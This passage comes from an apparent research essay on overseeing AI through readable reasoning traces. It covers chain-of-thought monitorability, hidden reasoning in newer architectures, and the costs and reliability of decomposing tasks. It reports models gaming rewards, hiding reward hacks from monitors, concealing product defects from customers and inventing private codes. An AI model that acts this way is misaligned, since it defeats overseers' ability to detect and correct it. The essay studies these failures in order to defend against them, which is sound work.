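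Reppert and colleagues expected machines to do almost all the supervision eventually, while people could still in principle understand any part of the process. Recent results are mixed at best. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the three graded models, the jury matched the human grades 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53%. Across all three graded models, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

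In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a model's false claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was false because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury was judging a whole analysis at once. A checker asked only where those functions stop might have caught the error, but Li, Ma and colleagues didn't test that. Their result does show that a checker can miss a mistake even with a readable record and plenty of context.

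Current systems with subagents don't make external reasoning any easier to read. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), the orchestrator receives a subagent's result but not its intermediate reasoning, which keeps the orchestrator's context uncluttered. The orchestrator therefore can't check how the subagent reached its result. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) warns that decomposition can introduce new failures that are harder to audit, including deadlocks and opaque coordination among agents. To explain a deadlock, an auditor may have to look at several steps together and work out why two components were waiting for each other.

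### Why judge steps instead of results?

If reading traces is this much trouble, developers might prefer to train systems on their results. Ought's main safety argument against this starts from the premise that what people want is hard to measure. Nobody can completely specify a long-term goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would object to if they understood it. Developers have to use measurable substitutes, which don't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. This premise is hard to dispute. For example, a user who rates advice about iron after a week is mostly rating whether it sounded sensible.

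Training then favours whatever raises the measure. For a weak system, that will often mean doing the job better. Ought expects that a sufficiently capable system will eventually find it easier to interfere with the measurement, for example by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. How soon this happens depends on how capable the system is and how well people protect the measure, but Ought seems right that training pushes systems towards interference.

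Process-based training does not use the final measure, so a component gains nothing by gaming it. But reviewers' judgement of each step is also a measure, and a component can game it by learning what reviewers like to read. Small steps help because reviewers can check a bias rating against the same paper that the component received. If they only glance at the explanation instead, they are again rewarding what seems good.

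The argument also assumes that people can split a task into steps they are able to judge, and that good steps add up to a good result. All 120 checks on the iron papers could be correct and the combined result still wrong, because five papers described the same patients. Side effects are a more serious version of this problem. If a plan would harm people in a way that appears in no component's reasoning, the trace may accurately record that reasoning and contain nothing alarming, so supervisors would have to foresee the harm themselves.

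Finally, each component has to keep to its role. End-to-end training doesn't ensure this, and MuZero's "world model" is an example. Ought called process supervision "safety by construction", which is too strong for a system that still contains neural networks trained partly on outcomes. Ought relied on components having too little computation and memory to hide much. That is reasonable for a small model checking one paper, but much less so for a powerful model doing the same job.

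## Does the record stay informative as each component grows more capable?

Ought assumed that a component could do little hidden computation between reading its input and writing its verdict. That was reasonable when language models could make little progress on a problem without writing out intermediate steps. Newer models can make more progress without writing, so the same one-line verdict may now result from much more unrecorded computation.

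### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time. For each token, a transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which can build on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can take in one pass. Researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in a single pass its depth. To take more steps, the model has to output an intermediate result as text and read it back in. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

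Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer does one step, and a problem needs 10,000 dependent steps. The network then has to produce about 100 tokens to solve it. Real networks are much messier, but chain of thought helps them for roughly this reason.

The safety researcher Tomek Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called it lucky that agents reason in human language. Ten years earlier, he said, people expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, which would have left supervisors with only the agents' behaviour to monitor. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

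Reading a model's reasoning seems to help in monitoring it. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did far better than those that saw only its actions and outputs, and that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference version of this work, concluded that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

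### What OpenAI found in November 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how a model's training and architecture affect monitorability, which is how well people can identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It used two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing a chain of thought. CoT controllability, as OpenAI had defined it in March, is a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that reduce monitorability.

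The ability to reason without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and also with some architectural changes. A base model is a network trained to predict text, before any further training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If it assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

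Better prediction plausibly has this effect because people often write down a result without the working. To predict "148" after "37 × 4 =", a network has to do the multiplication (or remember the answer) before it produces the next token. Pretraining therefore directly rewards some unwritten reasoning, and a lower perplexity probably means the network has learned more of it.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how well the finished models work without a chain of thought. In the same post, draganover asks all frontier labs to publish how perplexity relates to their models' "no-CoT time horizons", as OpenAI has already done. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long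 they would take a person.

A correlation like this can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves between models, such as size and data. That matters less for forecasting, because developers will keep lowering perplexity.

The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and additional post-training. OpenAI thought controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. In November, however, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, can increase controllability, as can training on model-generated data. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

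Controllability also varies between developers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) pointed out in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability because they measure what a model can do rather than what it does. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its chain of thought may never use that ability to hide anything. A model that scores low on both can also leave things out, as the model in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests did when a user suggested a wrong answer. OpenAI still concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. It had little reason to exaggerate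 this, since its own safety cases rely on monitoring.

### How much does GPT-6 Astra think out of sight?

The debate about architecture became public in September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, reported that the model used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Such a network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

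People worried that this was a step towards "neuralese", reasoning that happens in a model's activations and that humans can't reliably read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that the model used recurrence.

In the example with 100 layers, doubling the depth would reduce the minimum from about 100 tokens to about 50. Hashim takes Pachocki's figure to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, which would hardly count as neuralese. This is reasonable, but the figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because depth limits the number of dependent steps in a pass, not how much a network achieves with them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better-trained network of the same depth could solve much harder problems in one pass, as OpenAI's own finding about perplexity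 suggests.

A week after the report, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still described the architecture as rumour and questioned whether looping had anything to do with hidden reasoning. In December, draganover still wrote only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. Reports about the model's behaviour were less tentative. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as both more capable and harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought it did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin also noted that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which had recommended that developers evaluate and report this.

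If models' growing ability to reason without writing comes mostly from looping, developers who want readable reasoning can avoid looped architectures, with some loss of performance. If it comes mostly from better pretraining, they can't avoid it without giving up much of what makes new models better. In OpenAI's November study, both looping and better pretraining helped models reason without writing, so avoiding looping would probably only slow the trend.

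The trend extends beyond one model. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by training on it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

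Cheng quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

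If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. A monitor that searched for the relevant words would therefore have detected about 10% fewer hacks while the number it missed quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so the reasoning hadn't become useless.

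Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. However, two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also make reasoning less informative, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking reasoning. And since the output depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning may make safe outputs more likely, in which case training reinforces that reasoning. The researchers found two mitigations that helped.

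This is awkward for process-based training, because feedback on steps is feedback on the reasoning. If reviewers mark down a step for admitting to a shortcut, they are deliberately giving the kind of feedback on reasoning that Google gave by accident. Ought's small steps let reviewers judge each verdict against its paper, which avoids some of this problem.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

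There is also evidence that training can make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own outputs. The method needs no labelled misbehaviour or monitor, so the model doesn't learn what would satisfy a particular monitor.

Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and o the output. The quantity to increase is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, the researchers have the model answer the same prompt several times, and then calculate how likely each output is under its own reasoning and under the reasoning from the other attempts. The reward for one attempt is

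r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and p̄(o | x) is its average probability across all the attempts' reasoning.

For example, suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% under its own reasoning and 20% under each of three others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer has a probability of 80% under all four, the reward is zero, even if the reasoning reads well, because the model would have been just as likely to give that answer after any of the other three.

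A model could game this reward by inventing a private code in which certain phrases stand for certain outputs. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also focus training on the least informative reasoning, because average informativeness could otherwise rise while the worst cases stayed bad.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative. One was a small model that had learned to cheat on programming problems and hide this from a monitor. It wrote code that passed the tests it could see but failed others.

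| | Before | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that are correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all solutions to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less rather than confessing more. The monitor still missed over 60% of the cheating that remained.

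Another model had learned to conceal product defects from customers. After training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant cases instead of 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of those denials instead of 39.5%. The third model had learned to keep its reasoning short. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24%.

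The method also helped with a model whose reasoning nobody had tampered with. On three safety benchmarks, it made a small monitor three to ten percentage points better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning. The monitor's balanced accuracy was still only 66% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A further test checked whether any passage in the reasoning noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. Before training, only 42% of answers to hard science questions from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had such a passage. After training, 46% did, a change within the margin of error, and the reasoning had grown from 71 sentences to 115.

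*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods and also found general improvements in monitorability. The size of the improvement varied with the model and the monitor, and the paper's two measures sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks.

So models don't necessarily become harder to monitor as they improve. But Anwar and colleagues used deliberately constructed test models, and acknowledge that the gains may not extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The method also leaves a model able to reason without writing. It has a mathematical limit too, because the written reasoning can't provide more information about the output than there is uncertainty to remove. If a capable model gives exactly the same answer to a question every time, no reasoning can earn a reward, even if the model needed it.

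### Does any of this apply to composed systems?

All of these experiments used single models, each writing in one context. Applying their results to composed systems is an inference, and some carry over better than others.

The most encouraging difference from a single model is that components with separate contexts still have to write messages to each other, however much they can work out silently. If a fixed program requires 120 verdicts on iron papers, the trace will contain 120 verdicts, even if the model could have done the whole review without writing anything down. A single model's chain of thought has no such minimum and can shrink to nothing as the model gets better at unwritten reasoning.

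But the program only guarantees that the verdicts exist. A capable model that receives one iron trial might recognise it, remember how other researchers criticised it, guess what the review is for and let all this affect its verdict. Separate contexts keep the user's wishes out of the component's input, but the component can still use what it already knows or can guess. The more it can do with that knowledge in a single pass, the less a reader can learn from a short verdict about how the component reached it.

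With an orchestrator, even the number of messages can fall as models improve. A weak model has to split "Do iron tablets help people with anaemia?" into many pieces, while a strong one may hand the whole question to a single subagent. If a task needs a fixed amount of work and each component can do ten times as much of it unseen, the system can finish with roughly a tenth of the messages. The trace can therefore become less informative without anyone hiding anything.

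The last step is especially weak because the final component often receives the original question too. Separate contexts made a 2023 model's answers depend more on its recorded steps, but a model that can answer the question unaided needs those steps less. The benefit of separate contexts will probably shrink in newer models, unless the designer withholds the question from the final component or uses ordinary code to combine the verdicts.

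The messages are also limited evidence. They are components' outputs, and OpenAI found that monitoring outputs and actions alone works far worse than reading the chain of thought. Operators should therefore store each component's own reasoning alongside its messages. That reasoning may be short, because each component gets a small task and may be able to solve it without writing out its steps.

The accident Google had could probably happen with any component whose messages developers train. If reviewers penalise a screening model for writing "I only read the abstract", it may learn to omit that sentence while still reading only the abstract.

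Developers could adapt Anwar and colleagues' measure to composed systems by swapping messages between runs and calculating how much the final answer's probability changes. If it hardly changes, the final component probably isn't using the messages. Training components separately may also offer some protection against private codes, because the receiver can't learn a new code from the sender. End-to-end training would remove that protection.

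Developers can also choose weaker models for the steps they most want to inspect. A small model that can check one paper for bias and do little else still fits Ought's original assumption, but it can only help with tasks that can be split into pieces small enough for it.

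## Which tasks can be solved well in separate steps?

If a task doesn't split well into separate steps, developers who use a composed system for its readable record have to accept worse answers than a single model would give, as well as higher costs. Ought's experiments with people give some early evidence on how well reasoning can be split this way.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans ran a relay for Ought on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player, who hadn't seen the earlier work, took over. This continued until someone computed the right answer, which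 the website could confirm.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, working for a total of 48 hours. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32. This comparison is biased against the relay because the players spread their time over too many problems, only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and hardly anyone had practised. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than a player working alone.

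The longest relay chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when the next step was clear, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

A test for prime numbers makes a good separate task because its description is short and whoever uses it doesn't need to know how it works. A bug is much harder to hand over because it could be anywhere, and a player has to understand both the problem and the code to recognise it. In Ought's tree, the prime-number task would have gone to someone who never saw the rest, whereas relay players had to catch up on everything. The relay is therefore better evidence about passing on unfinished work than about isolated sub-questions.

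### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought also tried splitting tasks into isolated sub-questions, but any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives this as one reason it switched to splitting the evaluation of answers instead. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. In the evaluation experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters of an album review had to choose between the answers of two experts who had read all of it, one honest and one trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge with the same problem. These trees also grew large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one for over two months, through 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, without answering the original question.

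Ought (2020) then tested a simpler version with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the others, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

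Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the system accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was 91%, its recall (the share of true claims it accepts) was 42%, and its accuracy was 69%. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and another rule gave 55% accuracy on the same judgements. Participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on this choice.

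One of the misjudged claims was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to confirm the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal. Larger trees might help with problems like this, as Ought expected, but someone first has to notice that "kids" is ambiguous, and a person who has read the whole review is most likely to do so.

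### Is a company a fair comparison?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted such results. In August 2022 he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, and argued that real bureaucracies are incompetent mainly because coordination is hard, even when nearly everyone means well. It is still hard even though people have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to solve the problem. For example, when a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract together, the owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would usually expect a better contract from an owner who also knows the law.

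Wentworth agreed that some work, such as a production line, splits well. He objected to relying on decomposition in general, because if a safety plan depends on it, every sub-problem must also split, at every level, and one that doesn't can ruin the result. Similarly, a commenter with engineering experience said that the best way for their teams to fix a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm, which nobody would think of if they had been told only about the laser.

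Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he predicted that one problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises in pieces without extra tricks, and didn't think Ought had expected it either. He thought Ought chose hard tasks because success would have supported a safety argument, and failure wouldn't have shown that factored cognition was hopeless.

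Shah also thought that trees of AI models differ from companies in important ways. Engineers can work out an elaborate way to cooperate once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to teach it to each employee. Trees can also be much larger, since if each copy asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate an organisation with 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation and wanted people to test it, but he didn't accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

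Wentworth seems right about size, at least until someone shows a large tree succeeding where smaller ones fail. If Shah is right that small human trees can't refute the idea, they also can't do much to support it. But their dispute was about whether nearly all thinking can be split up, and someone building a system to review iron trials only needs to know whether that task can be.

### Fifty steps at 99%

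Even a task that splits cleanly into separate steps can fail because it has too many of them. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody checks them, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. For 50 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that do short tasks reliably but fail almost systematically on long ones because small errors compound.

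Suppose a checker examines every step, catches nine mistakes in ten and gets them corrected. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 50 steps are right rises to about 95%. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, the chance is 78%. A single check at the end, even a perfect one, is less useful. With one complete rerun when the first attempt fails, the system succeeds about 84% of the time, and the rerun repeats all 50 steps to fix what may have been one error.

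*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single agents spent the least effort on verification and mostly did it just before stopping. The pass rate rose from 36% in the third of runs with the least verification to 74% in the third with the most. Some of that gap may exist because runs that are going well are more likely to reach verification.

The formula assumes that steps stay equally hard and that any error is fatal. When steps get harder, accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts, as it did in EleutherAI's early tests with GPT-3. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on arithmetic expressions with one level of nesting. If each further level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy at three levels would have been about 29%. It was 17%, still far better than the 2% GPT-3 scored when it answered directly.

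The iron recipe tolerates errors better. Misjudging one paper out of 40 may hardly change the summary, because the verdicts don't depend on one another. Errors compound mainly in chains where each step builds on the previous one.

### One agent or a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 configurations of nine models, five designs and six benchmarks, though two of the benchmarks have results for only eight models. The designs were a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system simply joined, agents that debated one another, agents under a central orchestrator, and a hybrid in which agents had an orchestrator but could also contact each other directly. Each design had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

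| Benchmark | Success rate of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with a central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

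Compared with the single agent, an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent agents lowered it on the Minecraft task from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change from the single agent across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

The traces help explain the difference. In the financial task, different agents could read regulatory news, company filings and reports on operations, and the orchestrator could then combine what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent.

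Teams also use up their token budget on coordination. Kim and colleagues measured this overhead as the extra reasoning turns a team takes compared with a single agent. It was 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate, 285% with an orchestrator and 515% for the hybrid. With 4,800 tokens in total, a single agent can average about 670 tokens for each of its seven or so turns. The hybrid can average only about 110 for each of its 44 turns, which is very little for a step that has to keep track of a long plan.

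The study's most quoted numbers are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator that checks their work. Kim and colleagues used the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. The corresponding ratio for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. Central checking does seem to help, since teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents, but its effect on final answers is much smaller than 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

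Kim and colleagues also reported that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, because coordination takes effort even when there is little left to improve. But the threshold is best treated as a rough guide, since they calculated it from two estimated effects, and one of them, the effect of simply adding agents, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There are also exceptions in both directions. Debating agents improved on the single agent by 5.6% on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and an orchestrator lowered performance on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

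The threshold comes from a statistical model that predicts success from the task, the AI model and the team's coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little. The full model was better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task was much harder.

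### When a fresh start helps

Other findings on whether splitting helps seem to conflict. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. It offers a mathematical reason, the data processing inequality. When an agent summarizes its context C for another agent, the summary M can lose information about the answer Y but can't add any, so I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

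The inequality limits what information is available, but a model may not use everything in its context. Anchan and Sen (2026) argue in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that this explains much of the disagreement. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a team loses information at each handoff. Splitting a task is worthwhile once the mistakes it avoids outweigh the information it loses.

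The paper's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. With c tokens in its context, the agent gets a step right with probability e^(−g), where the loss g is 0.002 + 0.000005c. The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so the chance of a mistake grows from about 1% on the first transaction to 19% on the hundredth. Passing a 300-token summary to a fresh agent adds 0.02 to the total loss, which is equivalent to about a 2% chance of failure.

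A team could split the work by having a fresh agent take over after every five transactions. With these figures, a single agent gets all of the first ten transactions right 84% of the time and the team 85%, so splitting hardly matters at that length. Over 20 transactions, the single agent gets them all right 57% of the time and the team 71%. Over 50, the single agent's rate is 5.5% and the team's is 41%.

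Anchan and Sen chose those figures for illustration, but also tested the idea with a real model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much it lost in handoffs, and predicted that splitting the task would start to work better at ten steps. Splitting did work better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the team's success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one task and one model, and because they tried no length below 20 steps, they did not confirm the crossover at ten.

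This may explain why *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent runs, calls decomposition the most effective way to make long tasks more reliable. GLM-4.5 Air, one of the models studied, fell from 94.9% on short tasks to 66.7% on very long ones, and restarting an agent at each boundary between steps should prevent some of that decline. But someone has to find these boundaries. In a comparison that Anchan and Sen describe, an expert-designed decomposition raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5, while frameworks that organised the agents automatically failed on the same task.

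The crossover will also move as models improve. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the research organisation METR found that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled roughly every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. A model that makes fewer mistakes in a long context gains less from a fresh start. Developers who want readable steps may then find that the steps no longer improve accuracy.

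### A million steps without an error

The most extreme test so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate model call for every move and completed the puzzle without a mistake. They found that relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

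For each move, their system kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other. It also threw out badly formatted responses, which often indicate that the reasoning has gone wrong too. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99% reliability, requiring a lead of two votes completes the earlier 50-step task 99.5% of the time. For the million-step puzzle, a lead of three gives only about a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four raises that to about 99% but requires at least four calls per move. The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps because each extra vote makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely.

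Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If most calls misread a paper in the same way, more votes make the wrong verdict more certain. The puzzle also suits decomposition unusually well. The position of the disks can be described briefly, each move follows from it by a known rule, and Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance. An ordinary program could have solved the puzzle, but they used it to show that a long task doesn't have to become unreliable, and the result is convincing on that point.

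Splitting a task this finely is risky without voting. *LEAD* (2026) also found that long puzzles need decomposition, but that later steps can't correct earlier mistakes when every step runs in complete isolation. It proposes isolating steps only partly, so that they can look ahead. This may also weaken the separation between contexts, which Stuhlmüller relied on to keep traces complete.

### Can amplification continue indefinitely?

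Finding the steps is harder than carrying them out, and this difficulty bears on a question raised by Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment. Christiano's scheme needs a model that keeps improving as people amplify it, but AI companies mainly improve reasoning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers they can check. Dai wondered whether language models weren't good enough reasoners for amplification to work. If not, the problem could be human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked either, or perhaps no reasoner can improve without limit just by consulting copies of itself.

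One reply was that reinforcement learning already does something similar. A model spends a long time on a problem, and training then teaches it to reach the answer faster, much as distilling a tree does. But amplification was meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

The million-step result doesn't settle Dai's question because the task became longer without any single move becoming harder, and the system never had to discover a strategy. Evidence for unlimited amplification would have to show a tree finding new ways to split problems that its individual components couldn't solve, and doing so again after distillation.

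Another reply pointed out that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, however well the task is decomposed. A tree of any size can re-examine the 40 iron papers and find connections that earlier readers missed. But if none of the papers measured the side effect the person is worried about, someone still has to run a trial to measure it.

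## How much more does external reasoning cost, and how much longer does it take?

Even when a task splits well, a composed system has to repeat the whole decomposition for every question. Developers who distil the system into one network pay for training once and then for one call per question.

### A tree of 53 calls

Suppose a system splits each question into three and stops after three levels. The top component creates three sub-questions, those become nine, and the nine become 27, which the leaves of the tree answer directly. The 13 components above the leaves each run twice, once to split their question and once to combine the answers. That makes 26 calls, and the 27 leaves bring the total to 53.

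Each call reads 500 tokens and writes 400. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a call costs 2 cents, most of it for the output. OpenAI charges the same for its newest model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Fable 5.2 writes about 98 tokens a second, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), so 400 tokens take about four seconds. Adding a little time for reading the prompt gives an estimate of five seconds per call.

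The tree then costs $1.06 per question. The answer takes 265 seconds if the calls run one after another, or 35 seconds if each call starts as soon as its inputs are ready, because only seven calls then have to run in sequence (three rounds of splitting, one of answering the leaves and three of combining). A distilled network that needs one call of the same size costs $0.02 and takes five seconds.

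For a tree that splits each question into b parts to a depth of d, where each call takes t seconds,

calls = 2(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) + bᵈ

time in parallel = (2d + 1)t.

| Depth, with three parts per split | Calls | Cost | Time in parallel | Time in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $0.10 | 15 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 17 | $0.34 | 25 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 3 | 53 | $1.06 | 35 seconds | 4.4 minutes |
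| 4 | 161 | $3.22 | 45 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 5 | 485 | $9.70 | 55 seconds | 40 minutes |

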